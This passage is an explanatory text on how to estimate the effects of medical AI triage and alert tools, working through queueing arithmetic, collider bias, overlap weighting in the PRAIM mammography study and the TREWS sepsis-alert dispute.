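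Doctors don't always read scans in the order of the queue. *Discretionary Task Ordering*, a study of 2.4 million radiology readings, found that doctors grouped similar scans together and picked out those they expected to finish quickly, and that they did this more as they gained experience. Because scans had gone to the doctors' queues at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of changing the order. They found that changing it lowered productivity. According to Health Imaging, the researchers calculated that keeping to the order would have saved 2,494 hours a year.

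The bias could reverse if readers put off difficult scans. The sickest patients may have the most difficult scans because they cannot lie still, and slow reading would then look harmful even if it isn't. Researchers therefore can't assume the direction of the bias in advance.

### A causal graph of the queue

A causal graph is a diagram in which each arrow shows a direct influence of one variable on another. For a CTPA scan, the main arrows are:

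- hospital and date → whether the tool is running, how urgent the cases are, and how many readers are on duty
- urgency, ward, hour and staffing → the scan's position on arrival, and also the patient's risk of death
- the clot → the AI prediction, and also the patient's risk of death
- position on arrival and the flag → final position → time of the report → treatment → survival
- the flag → the reader's diagnosis → treatment → survival.

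To compare patients scanned with and without the tool, researchers have to account for differences in urgency and staffing without removing the effects of the tool's flag. They can do this by adjusting for the state of the queue when the scan arrived, before the AI returned a result.

Adjusting for the final position removes from the estimate any benefit that comes from a shorter wait. It can also create a new bias. Suppose a study includes only scans that readers opened within ten minutes. Before the hospital had the tool, all of these were emergencies, and 10% of the patients died. With the tool, half are emergencies and half are less urgent scans that a flag moved up, from patients whose mortality is 4%. Mortality in the group falls to 7%, even if the tool saved nobody. This is called collider bias, and it arises because urgency and the flag both affect the final position, so a study that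 selects scans by that position compares different mixes of patients before and after the rollout.

The times in the linked records therefore need different treatment.

| Recorded time | What affects it | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The patient's condition and the doctor's suspicion | Adjust for the priority of the order, the ward and the hour |
| Arrival in the queue | Urgency and delays at the scanner | Adjust for the number of scans waiting and readers on duty at this time |
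| AI result | How fast the tool works | Compare with the time of opening |
| Scan opened | Final position in the queue | Treat as an outcome |
| First report visible to the treating doctor | Final position and reading time | Treat as an outcome |

Adjusting for the number of scans waiting is safe only if the tool doesn't change how fast radiologists read. If it makes them faster, the queue will be shorter when the next scan arrives, and adjusting for its length will remove part of that benefit from the estimate. In that case, it is better to adjust for the planned number of readers and the number of scans arriving that hour.

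A scan can move in the queue after it arrives for reasons unrelated to the AI, such as a doctor phoning the radiologist because a patient is getting worse. If the log records who or what moved each scan, researchers can separate these moves from those caused by an AI flag.

### A queue with one reader

A simple calculation shows how much a flag can change the wait. One reader takes an average of 10 minutes per scan, and scans arrive at random at an average rate of 4.8 per hour. Reading times follow an exponential distribution, in which most scans are quick and a few take very long. The calculation assumes that the AI produces its result immediately and flags 10% of scans, and that flagged scans take no longer to read than others.

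Write S for the average reading time and ρ for the share of the time that the reader is busy. Here ρ is 4.8 × 10 / 60 = 0.8. If the reader takes scans in order of arrival, the average wait before a scan is opened is

W = ρS / (1 − ρ) = 0.8 × 10 / 0.2 = 40 minutes.

The wait is this long even though the reader is free a fifth of the time, because several scans sometimes arrive close together.

Now suppose that the reader finishes the scan in hand and then opens any flagged scans before the rest. With f for the share of scans flagged, the average waits are

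W(flagged) = ρS / (1 − fρ) = 8 / 0.92 = 8.7 minutes

W(other) = ρS / [(1 − fρ)(1 − ρ)] = 8 / (0.92 × 0.2) = 43.5 minutes.

Of the 8.7 minutes, an average of 8 are spent waiting for the reader to finish the current scan, and the remaining 0.7 are spent waiting for other flagged scans ahead in the queue. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues at the FDA, 2023) uses a mathematical model that instead assumes the reader interrupts the current scan as soon as a flag appears. Under that assumption, flagged scans in this example would wait less than a minute.

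A researcher with data only from after the rollout might compare flagged scans with the others and find a gap of 34.8 minutes. But the flag saves only 31.3 minutes, because without the tool the flagged scans would have waited 40 minutes, not 43.5. The comparison group is waiting longer because of the tool. In this model there is a simple correction:

time saved = (1 − f) × gap.

When the tool flags 10% of scans, the gap is about a ninth larger than the true saving. If it flagged half of all scans, the gap would be twice the true saving.

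The saving also depends heavily on how busy the reader is. The same formulas give these average waits, in minutes:

| Arrivals per hour | Reader busy | No tool | Flagged | Other | Saved per flagged scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 30% | 4.3 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| 3.0 | 50% | 10.0 | 5.3 | 10.5 | 4.7 |
| 4.8 | 80% | 40.0 | 8.7 | 43.5 | 31.3 |
| 5.4 | 90% | 90.0 | 9.9 | 98.9 | 80.1 |

The same software with the same accuracy could therefore save one minute at one hospital and more than an hour at another.

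### The patients who wait longer

Reordering a queue doesn't give the reader more time, so in the main example the average wait over all scans is still 40 minutes with the tool. Each flagged scan is read 31.3 minutes sooner, and for each one, nine other scans are read about 3.5 minutes later, which adds up to the same amount. Reordering therefore helps patients overall only if a minute of waiting does more harm to the average flagged patient than to the average patient who is passed over.

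Those other patients may not be in the study. A reader's queue can contain head scans and X-rays as well as CTPA scans, and a dataset of only CTPA scans leaves out most of the people whose reports the tool delayed.

Some of the patients who wait longer have the disease that the tool is meant to find. Thompson and Levine's group calculate the average wait for patients with the disease from the tool's sensitivity. If the tool in the example catches 90% of emboli, the average is

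0.9 × 8.7 + 0.1 × 43.5 = 12.2 minutes.

This is much better than 40 minutes, but the one patient in ten whose clot the AI missed waits longer than they would have without the tool. A study that reports only the average for all patients with an embolism would not show that longer wait.

*Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) simulated a reading queue using arrival and reporting times from a German university hospital. The AI looked for eight findings and sorted about a million simulated X-rays by urgency. Average turnaround fell from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes for a pneumothorax but rose from 80.2 to 113.9 minutes for normal X-rays. The rise was large because only 31% of the X-rays were normal, so most of the delay fell on a small group.

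In the simulation, the longest turnaround for a pneumothorax rose from 890 to 1,178 minutes because the AI missed some cases and sent them to the back of the queue. A rule that moved any X-ray to the front after a maximum wait cut this to 979 minutes and raised the average turnaround only to 38.5 minutes. The exact maximums matter less than the pattern, because each depends on a single scan and can vary by chance.

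Hospitals increasingly run several triage tools at once, which makes the delays harder to predict. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) models this for stroke imaging, where one tool might look for a blocked large artery in the brain and another for bleeding. The hospital can put all flagged scans in one group at the front of the queue, or rank them by how urgent each condition is. Ranking usually saves more time than grouping for patients with the most urgent condition, but makes the other flagged patients wait longer. Patients with an urgent condition that no tool looks for can wait considerably longer.

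In the one-reader example, suppose each of two tools flags a different 10% of scans. If all flagged scans form one group, they wait 9.5 minutes on average. If the hospital reads the first tool's flagged scans before the second's, the average waits are 8.7 and 10.4 minutes. Either way, unflagged scans wait an average of 47.6 minutes instead of 40, including scans from patients with a type of bleed that neither tool detects.

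Delays of this size can matter in stroke. Thompson and Levine's group cite a meta-analysis in which, for every 15 minutes sooner that treatment started, 3.9% of patients with a blocked large artery had less disability. They use this figure to convert time saved in the queue into the number of patients helped. This assumes that treatment starts earlier by all of the time saved, which is doubtful if the stroke team looks at the images without waiting for the report.

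Few clinical studies have looked for harm from delays. *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (Agarwal, Wood and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 studies of AI for brain scans and found two in which the tool reordered the queue. In one, the median time to report non-urgent scans that the AI flagged fell from 512 to 19 minutes. In the other, the average time for flagged scans fell from 674 to 70 minutes for outpatients and from 390 to 352 minutes for inpatients, with no significant change for emergency patients. Neither study examined what happened to patients whose scans were not flagged, including those whose bleed the AI missed.

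Hospitals can estimate such delays before they buy a tool. The FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* lists a free simulator called Multi-QuCAD, published in May 2026. It sends each simulated patient through two versions of the same queue, with and without the AI, and so produces both potential waits for the same scan, whereas a real hospital can observe only one. The estimates are unreliable if the hospital's figures for arrivals, reading times or staffing are wrong.

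### Turnaround before and after AI

Most evidence from real hospitals compares turnaround before and after a hospital introduced a tool. In Texas, Kiran Batra's team compared 1,335 CTPA scans from October 2018 to March 2019 with 1,166 from the same months a year later, all from regular working hours. Yee reports in *AI reduces report turnaround time for PE-positive CTPA exams* that average turnaround for scans that showed an embolism fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. The wait before a reader started the report fell from 33.4 to 21.4 minutes, while the time from starting to finishing it hardly changed, as we would expect from a tool that moves scans up the queue.

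A quieter department could also explain the shorter waits. The second period had 13% fewer CTPA scans, and if other scans had also become less frequent, waits would have fallen without any AI. Waits for scans without a clot could help separate the two explanations. They should also have fallen if the department was quieter, but risen slightly if the AI moved flagged scans ahead in the queue.

Flagging saved the most time on scans that doctors had ordered as routine, where the wait fell from 43.7 to 15.3 minutes, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-assisted tool cuts CTPA report turnaround, exam wait times* (2023). If a scan is already near the front of the queue because the doctor marked it as urgent, a flag can do little to shorten its wait.

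Workload may explain much of the disagreement between studies. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, using 11,252 CTPA scans from the University of Chicago. They measured the time from the end of the scan to the first preliminary report and compared it with a queue model's predictions.

| Scans showing an embolism | Before AI | With AI | Time saved | 95% confidence interval | Predicted saving |
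|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min | 5.9 to 38.6 | 29.6 min |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min | −11.1 to 16.7 | 2.1 min |

On average, a new scan of any type arrived every 2.2 minutes in working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times. At the study's reading times, three readers would have been busy about 95% of the time in working hours and 64% at other times. The queue model predicts a large time saving in working hours and very little at other times.

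The match is less convincing than it looks. The records didn't show how many readers were available. The department usually had three or four, and the researchers assumed three. With four, the model would have predicted almost no time saved during working hours. The difference between the two observed savings is also uncertain. It is about 19 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −2 to 41, so the data don't firmly establish that the tool saved more time during working hours.

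Bad timestamps are another weakness. The researchers dropped 5,327 of 16,579 scans (32%) because the report appeared to be finished before the scan was. Staff had entered the scan's end time by hand, often late. A fast report is more likely than a slow one to come before a late entry, so this filter removes fast reports more often. If the AI made more reports very fast, excluding them removed some of its measured benefit. The researchers think the difference between the periods is largely unaffected, because they applied the same rule to both.

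Thompson and colleagues also list earlier studies with very different results. Schmuelling's team found an average saving of 7 minutes, well within what chance could produce. Rothenberg's team found that average turnaround fell from 52.1 to 44.0 minutes, also not a significant change. The largest change was for incidental clots, which are found on scans done for other reasons. Reports on these scans can wait for days. Topff's team found that their median turnaround fell from 7,772 minutes, more than five days, to 148 minutes. Another study of incidental clots found no significant change.

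The Yale study of 484 emergency patients fits this pattern. It found no significant change in turnaround, treatment times or length of stay. Its patients had intermediate-high-risk or high-risk emboli, so many of their scans were probably already near the front of the queue. According to AuntMinnie, the tool notified readers with a pop-up message in the worklist. A busy reader can ignore such a message. The study also compared 2017–2019 with 2020–2022, so the pandemic may have hidden a small improvement.

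Patients at Yale did no worse after the slower night-time reports, but this is weak evidence that waiting is harmless, because the hour also affects who comes to the hospital. Readers may also have opened the most dangerous scans first at night, in which case patients for whom a delay mattered would have had fast reports at any hour.

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. Wismüller and Stockmaster (2020), in *A Prospective Randomized Clinical Trial for Measuring Radiology Study Reporting Time*, studied 620 head CT scans at a hospital in Rochester, New York, over two weeks. The AI found signs of bleeding in 122 of them, and a computer randomly hid about half the flags. When a scan had no visible flag, readers couldn't tell whether the AI had found nothing or the computer had hidden the result. Average turnaround was 73 minutes for the 66 scans with visible flags and 132 minutes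 for the 56 with hidden flags.

The 59-minute gap is large but imprecise. Turnaround varied so much between scans that the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 121 minutes. The researchers reported a significant result because they used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement.

Flagged and unflagged scans also shared a queue, so some of the gap may come from delays to the unflagged ones. This bias is probably small. Flagged scans were 11% of head scans and an even smaller share of everything the readers had to read, so under the simple queue formula the bias adds at most about 6 minutes to the gap. But the trial could not measure how much the tool delayed other patients, because flags were active throughout. A hospital would have to switch the tool on and off for whole days or shifts and compare all patients' waits to measure that delay.

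### Alerts that come too late to change the order

A flag can move a scan up the queue only if it arrives before a reader opens the scan. In the American embolism study, 99.7% of the median reader's alerts came after the scan was open, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report an average of 98.2% across 148 readers.

These figures limit how much time the tool could have saved by reordering the queue. On average, 1.8% of alerts came first, by an average of 20 minutes. Averaged over all flagged scans, that is 0.018 × 20 = 0.36 minutes, or about 22 seconds per scan. The estimate is rough because it multiplies two averages taken across readers, but even a saving ten times as large would be under four minutes per scan.

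Queue order also can't easily explain the study's results on speed, because the alerts came late. For scans with a diagnosed embolism, average "reading time" rose by about 23 minutes after the rollout, from 3.23 to 3.61 hours. This measure starts at the doctor's order, so it includes the scan and the waits before and after it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that readers may have spent longer reviewing flagged findings, but the median reader took only about 15 minutes from starting a draft to signing the report. Longer review would have to more than double that time to account for the increase, so delays before the reading are a more likely cause. Chance may also have contributed, since the confidence interval for the increase runs from about 1 to 46 minutes.

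If the alert times are right, position in the queue is a confounder in this study but hardly a mediator. Almost any effect on patients would have to come from changes in what readers diagnosed or how carefully they looked. The tool would also have delayed other patients very little, so it is more reasonable than usual to assume that one patient's scan doesn't affect another's outcome.

It is not clear why the alerts were so late. In the one-reader example with no priority, a tool that took five minutes to produce a result would be too late for 28% of scans at 4.8 arrivals an hour and 79% at 1.8 arrivals an hour. A figure above 99% suggests that readers opened CTPA scans almost immediately, that the AI was very slow, or that the logged time was not when the result became available. For example, the software might have moved a scan up the queue several minutes before it notified the reader.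 Separate log times for the AI result, the move in the queue and the notification would show which explanation is right.

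## When radiologists choose which scans to read with AI

In the American embolism study, a scan belongs to the AI period if its hospital had the tool on the date of the scan. In PRAIM, the German mammography study, a scan belongs to the AI group if a radiologist chose to read it with AI. Radiologists could see part of the AI's prediction before choosing, so the two groups differed from the start.

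PRAIM covers 461,818 women who attended 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For each scan, the 119 readers could choose either their usual software or an AI-supported viewer from the Berlin company Vara. Eisemann and colleagues put a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two readers submitted the report from Vara's viewer. The AI group had 260,739 women and the control group had 201,079. For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one reader had used the AI viewer.

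### Why readers switched viewers

The software tagged the least suspicious scans as normal, and the tag appeared in the worklist. Some readers opened Vara's viewer, worked quickly through the tagged scans and then went back to their usual software for the rest. The viewer listed the tagged scans separately, which made this easy.

Readers had practical reasons for choosing which scans to read in Vara's viewer. Untagged scans are more likely to go to a consensus conference, where readers look at each other's marks on the images. Marks from one program did not display reliably in the other, so it was simpler for readers to use the same software as their colleagues. For part of the study, Vara's viewer also lacked synchronised zoom, which enlarges all four images at once and helps with suspicious scans.

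The investigators had not expected this and learned of it during data collection, when radiologists described their habits in feedback sessions with the vendor. The tag appeared on 59.4% of scans in the AI group and 53.3% in the control group. That difference alone would have been hard to interpret, because it could also have arisen if the sites that used AI most had healthier patients. The radiologists' accounts showed that the tag itself influenced their choice of viewer.

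A gap of six percentage points matters here because nearly all the cancers were in untagged scans. Only 45 of the 2,881 diagnosed cancers were in scans tagged normal.

### Raw and adjusted results

The adjustment changed the result for cancer detection and reversed the result for recalls.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
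| Cancers found, adjusted for the tag only | 6.9 | 5.6 | +23% |
| Cancers found, adjusted for tag and readers | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted for the tag only | 46.6 | 36.4 | +28% |
| Recalls, adjusted for tag and readers | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

Eisemann and colleagues report the raw and the fully adjusted rates. The rows that adjust only for the tag are calculated from their published counts, by applying each group's rates for tagged and untagged scans to the whole study's mix of 57% tagged and 43% untagged.

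For cancer detection, the tag accounts for most of the change. The AI group had fewer suspicious scans, which made its advantage look smaller. After full adjustment, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is 5.7% to 30.8%.

Adjusting for the tag makes the AI group's recall rate look worse, because the group recalled more women despite having fewer suspicious scans. The difference disappears only after adjusting for readers. The radiologists who used AI most were apparently those who recall many women anyway, or who work at sites that do. Alternatively, AI may raise recalls among readers who use it for almost every scan, which the study could miss because its method gives those readers little weight. The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on how well the study separates the effect of AI from the effect of who chose to use it.

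Some of the extra cancers may be overdiagnosed. Ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, accounted for 0.6 of the one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues expect to need two to three years of follow-up to see whether earlier detection leads to fewer interval cancers.

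### How overlap weighting works

The propensity score, written e, is the estimated probability that a scan is in the AI group, given what was known beforehand. In PRAIM it depends on the tag and on the reader set, which is the combination of radiologists who read the scan. If a reader set uses AI for 90% of its tagged scans, every tagged scan that set reads has e = 0.9.

Overlap weighting gives every AI scan a weight of 1 − e and every other scan a weight of e. Scans that went the less usual way for their type therefore count more. With Y = 1 if doctors diagnose cancer and 0 if not, the two weighted detection rates are

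AI group: Σ(1 − e)Y / Σ(1 − e)

Control group: ΣeY / Σe,

where each sum runs over the scans in that group.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that AI makes no difference to detection, and that readers prefer to use it for tagged scans.

| | Tagged normal | Untagged |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Cancers per 1,000 scans | 0.2 | 14 |
| Share in the AI group (e) | 90% | 40% |
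| AI scans × weight | 5,400 × 0.1 = 540 | 1,600 × 0.6 = 960 |
| Other scans × weight | 600 × 0.9 = 540 | 2,400 × 0.4 = 960 |

The raw detection rate is 3.4 per 1,000 with AI and 11.2 without it, so the tool appears to make readers miss most cancers. After weighting, both groups contain the equivalent of 540 tagged and 960 untagged scans. Both then have a rate of

(540 × 0.2 + 960 × 14) / 1,500 = 9.0 per 1,000,

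and the false difference is gone.

The older method, inverse propensity weighting, gives a scan read with AI a weight of 1/e and any other scan a weight of 1/(1 − e), where e is the probability that the scan is read with AI. If a reader set used AI for only one scan in 100, each of its AI scans would count as 100 scans, whereas an overlap weight never exceeds 1. A single cancer among those AI scans could noticeably change the inverse-weighted result.

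### Why the tag and the readers were enough in theory

Eisemann and colleagues drew a causal graph to decide what to adjust for. Cancer makes a normal tag less likely, and the tag influences which viewer the reader chooses. Cancer also determines whether there is anything to diagnose, so it is a confounder, but nobody knows at the time of reading which women have it.

Adjusting for the tag solves this problem if cancer affects the choice of viewer only through the tag. Among scans with the same tag, the choice would then be unrelated to whether the woman has cancer. The readers are a separate confounder because radiologists differ in how much they use AI and in how many cancers they find, so the propensity score also includes the reader set.

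The investigators could do this because Vara's silent predictions included the tag for all 201,079 women in the control group. If Vara had stored predictions only for scans in its own viewer, the investigators could not have compared tagged scans in the AI group with tagged scans in the control group.

Adjusting for the tag is also safe because the software produced it before the reader chose a viewer. But adjusting for whether the reader saw or accepted a safety net alert would remove part of the tool's effect, because both were consequences of using the tool. The alert appeared only after a reader using AI had judged a scan unsuspicious.

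Other differences between the groups had little effect on the estimated increase in detection. Dense breast tissue, which makes cancers harder to see, was more common in the AI group (36.4% against 31.4%). But adding breast density, age, screening round and the presence of a supervising radiologist to the propensity score left the estimated increase unchanged at 17.6%. Adjusting for individual readers instead of reader sets gave an estimate of 19.0%.

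The team also used the silent predictions to estimate what would happen if no radiologist read the tagged scans. The number of scans to read would fall by 57%, detection would still be 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would be 15% lower. These estimates assume that readers would judge the remaining scans as they do now, even though cancer would be more than twice as common among them.

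### Choosing the method by simulation

The original analysis plan had no way to correct for radiologists choosing scans by their tag. The team therefore tested possible corrections on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. In *Simulation-based selection of a propensity-score weighting approach*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2024) describe five scenarios in which the tag influenced the choice of viewer to different degrees. They generated 1,000 datasets for each scenario and analysed them with four methods.

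| Method | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | Clearly biased |
| Inverse propensity weighting | Clearly biased |
| Inverse weighting without the most extreme scores | Nearly unbiased, but less precise |
| Overlap weighting | No relevant bias, and the highest power |

The study's first aim was to show that detection with AI was no more than 10% lower than without it. With overlap weighting, the study had at least a 79.7% chance of showing this in every scenario, and a 94.6% chance in the scenario that matched early data on how readers behaved.

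The simulation is a good reason to prefer overlap weighting to the other three methods. It is weaker evidence that the PRAIM result is unbiased, because the simulated readers' choice of viewer depended only on factors the team had programmed. Vara funded the simulation study, and three of its six authors worked for the company.

### Whom the weighted estimate describes

Weighting changes which women the result applies to. In the invented example, the detection rate across all 10,000 scans is 5.7 per 1,000, but the weighted rate is 9.0. Untagged scans make up 40% of all scans but 64% of the weighted groups, because readers were more evenly divided about whether to use AI on them.

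Overlap weighting can give a different result from the population average if the tool helps some scans more than others. Suppose AI finds 10% more cancers in untagged scans and makes no difference to tagged ones. The average effect across the whole population is then 0.56 extra cancers per 1,000 women, but overlap weighting gives 0.9. Both figures are correct, but the second mainly reflects scans that radiologists might have read either with or without AI.

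The overlap estimate weights each type of scan by the number of scans times e(1 − e), where e is the share read with AI. The value of e(1 − e) is 0.25 when readers use AI for half of the scans, 0.09 when they use it for 90%, and zero when they always or never use it. PRAIM's published counts imply that 160 of the 547 reader sets had no scans in the AI group and 62 had none in the control group, so the estimate comes almost entirely from the other 325.

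The 17.6% increase therefore applies to mammograms read by radiologists who moved between the two viewers. A screening programme that wants to make AI compulsory would also need to know how it would affect readers who avoided it. They might gain more because they have had no help so far, or less because they distrust the tool and would ignore it.

### Suspicious scans are not all alike

The tag divides scans into normal and not normal. The second group contains 43% of PRAIM's scans, including some that only just missed a normal tag and some with an obvious tumour. If readers treated these two kinds of scan differently, adjusting for the tag leaves some of the bias in place.

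Suppose that 400 of the 4,000 untagged scans in the invented example are highly suspicious and contain 40 of the 56 cancers. Radiologists use AI for 20% of these and 42% of the other untagged scans, so the overall share is still 40%. The tool again has no effect. An analyst who knows only the tag would calculate the same weights as before and get a detection rate of 6.0 per 1,000 with AI and 11.1 without it, so the tool would appear to reduce detection by almost half.

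PRAIM's figures suggest some imbalance of this kind, but in the other direction. The most suspicious scans, identified in both groups by the safety net's threshold, made up 3.7% of untagged scans in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group. If a fifth of them showed cancer, this difference would add about 0.3 cancers per 1,000 women to the AI group, almost a third of the reported increase. The bias may be much smaller, because the imbalance could come from differences between reader sets, which the study adjusts for. A propensity score with three categories (normal, unclassified and safety net) would help show how large the bias is.

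The result for aggressive tumours is also odd. After adjustment, readers in the AI group found 0.6 grade 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 in the control group. It is hard to see how AI could have caused this. Tumours missed because readers trusted a normal tag would be too few to explain the gap, since control readers found only 0.23 cancers of any grade per 1,000 scans with that tag. Chance is a plausible explanation because the study made many such comparisons. Missing data on tumour grade or a remaining difference between the groups could also be responsible.

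Readers may have switched viewers for reasons that no AI score can capture. A woman's group depended on the viewer her readers used to submit their reports. A reader could have opened a scan in Vara's viewer, noticed something suspicious and moved to the other viewer for its zoom. The choice of viewer would then depend on what the reader saw in the image, and AI would look worse than it is. Researchers could use a log of every viewer in which a reader opened the scan to see how often this happened.

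The investigators also ran a placebo test and found no sign of remaining bias from the readers' habits. Their analysis code is public as *Code & supporting documents for "Nationwide real-world implementation of AI"*, with the anonymised data in a separate archive, so other researchers can try different adjustments. The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this source of bias by randomising women, as Lund University notes.

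### Readers who hover over a flag

Readers also choose what to do with a prediction that is already on the screen. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues compared how long flagged scans took to reach a final report when the reader hovered the cursor over the AI's key image and when the reader didn't.

| Minutes to the final report | With hovering | Without hovering |
|---|---|---|
| Average across readers | 30.1 | 52.1 |
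| Median reader | 17.0 | 18.2 |

Average reading time was 22 minutes shorter when readers hovered to see the AI's evidence, but median reading time was about one minute shorter. When the researchers compared each reader's own scans, the median saving was 1.4 minutes, and at least a quarter of readers were slower when they hovered. The 22-minute gap must come from a minority of readers with very long times.

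Interruptions could produce this pattern even if hovering saves no time, because going home mid-report can both keep a radiologist from hovering over the alert and delay the report. Suppose an uninterrupted report takes 17 minutes and one left until the next shift takes 340. If radiologists leave 4% of reports until the next shift when they hover over the alert and 11% when they don't, the average times are about 30 and 53 minutes.

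Timing adds another bias because the clock starts at the alert, which usually arrives when the scan is already open. A reader who has nearly finished may sign the report a minute later without looking at the AI's image, and such scans make the group without hovering look faster. The comparison therefore has at least two biases in opposite directions, and its net error is unknown. Starting the clock when the reader opens the scan would not fully solve this, since a long reading would still leave more time to hover.

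The link between hovering and agreement is just as hard to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues divided 153 readers into four groups by how often they hovered.

| Flags the reader hovered over | Flags the reader accepted |
|---|---|
| 8% | about 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | about 81% |

One suggested explanation is that readers in the lowest group bypass the tool, while those in the highest examine its evidence and find reasons to reject it. Moderate use might then be a "sweet spot". But difficult images could lead a radiologist both to look at the AI's evidence more often and to reject more flags. In that case, telling the radiologist to look at the evidence less often would not make the images less difficult. The groups are also small, with about 38 readers each, and readers with a few flags count as much as those with thousands.

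PRAIM's reading times are also hard to interpret because the investigators could measure them only in Vara's viewer. Without times from the usual software, nobody can tell how much the tag sped up reading.

To estimate whether hovering helps, a hospital could randomly vary how easy the key image is to see, for instance by opening it automatically on some flagged scans. The analysis would compare all scans with and without automatic opening, whatever the reader did next.

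### Prompt and late responses to a sepsis alert

The best-known dispute over this kind of comparison comes from outside radiology. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and patients need antibiotics quickly. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) analyses health records and alerts hospital staff to patients who may have it. In 2022, a Johns Hopkins team led by Roy Adams compared sepsis patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. After adjustment, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert was confirmed promptly.

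Clinicians decided for themselves when to respond to an alert. Those who already suspected sepsis may have responded sooner, and they would also have given antibiotics sooner without the alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a study of clinicians who used the system, gives a reason to suspect this. The version at their hospital raised an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared, and the staff may already have noticed that sign.

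Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, tested the objection with simulated alerts that could not have helped any patient. They used the records of more than 650,000 emergency visits at two health systems and chose when each alert would appear by coin flips. Doctors often order lactate, a blood test, when they suspect sepsis. The team put 60% of the patients who already had a lactate result above 1 mmol/L into a "prompt" group and everyone else into a control group.

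In the first health system, 3.3% of the "prompt" group died, compared with 6.4% of the controls. In the second, 3.6% and 5.1% died. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, illness severity and lactate level, and disappeared only when they also adjusted for whether the patient had a lactate result. Doctors order the test when they are already worried about a patient, and the value of the result doesn't fully capture that worry.

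The experiment shows that such a bias can create a large difference in mortality. It doesn't establish how much of the TREWS result was bias, because Nemati and colleagues built a very strong link into their rule by excluding everyone without a lactate result from the "prompt" group. In their reply, *Addressing the 'coin flip model' and the role of 'process of care'*, Adams, Henry and Saria (2022) reported how strong the link was among the real patients.

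| Ordered before the alert | Confirmed within 3 hours (4,220 patients) | Not confirmed within 3 hours (2,657 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate test | 73.6% | 64.6% |
| Blood culture | 70.1% | 51.4% |
| Fluids | 55.6% | 47.7% |

The critics were right that the two groups differed before the alert. Doctors had already ordered a blood culture, which checks for infection, for many more of the patients in the prompt group. But the lactate gap was nine percentage points, far smaller than in the coin-flip experiment. When Adams and colleagues added these orders, the time of day, and the number of recent admissions and alerts to their analysis, the difference in mortality shrank from 3.3 to 2.73 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 4.52).

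That answers the specific criticism but doesn't remove the underlying problem, because an order is only a rough sign of suspicion. One doctor may order a culture because they are nearly certain of sepsis, while another orders the same culture as routine. Adding rough measures of suspicion removed about a sixth of the apparent benefit, and better measures might remove more. Both sides also had commercial interests. Two of the critics had founded a company, Healcisio, and Suchi Saria of the TREWS team was affiliated with another, Bayesian Health.

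Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so even with perfect adjustment, the study would estimate only the benefit of a prompt response over a late one. That isn't enough to decide whether hospitals should install the system, because the estimate leaves out any harm from false alarms, which may distract staff from other patients. Clinicians at the TREWS hospitals confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

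Later summaries can omit this distinction. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review article, reports that mortality "was reduced" when clinicians acted on alerts within three hours, which implies that the response caused the whole difference. Randomised evidence is rare. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found 11 studies of machine-learning alerts, of which three measured the effects on care or patients and one was a randomised trial. In that trial at a hospital in Thailand, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had the alert, compared with about 60% under usual care. This comparison includes patients whose alerts staff ignored, so it measures the effect of providing the tool.

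A radiology study that compares accepted with rejected flags, or fast with slow responses, has the same weakness as the TREWS comparison. Radiologists probably accept a flag most readily when the clot is obvious, and they may have seen it before the alert appeared. Those who respond quickly may also be better radiologists, whose patients would have done well without the tool.

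## Separating the tool's effect from readers' skill and experience

If a department's readers become more skilled while it is introducing an AI tool, its results will improve even if the tool does nothing. Suppose experienced readers miss 4% of emboli and novices miss 8%. When experienced readers handle 40% of the scans, the department misses

0.40 × 4% + 0.60 × 8% = 6.4%

of emboli. When they handle 70%, it misses

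0.70 × 4% + 0.30 × 8% = 5.2%.

Misses have fallen by almost a fifth, although no individual reader has improved and no AI is involved. Among 10,000 scans with 1,000 emboli, readers miss 12 fewer. That is about half of the 25 misses that the tool prevented under the starting assumptions for the mortality calculation.

### Who was reading before and after the rollout

In the American embolism study, 309 readers signed reports before the rollout and 187 after it. Their average experience, counted from medical school graduation, rose from 13.3 to 15.8 years. The department seems to have become much smaller and somewhat more experienced, though both figures need careful interpretation.

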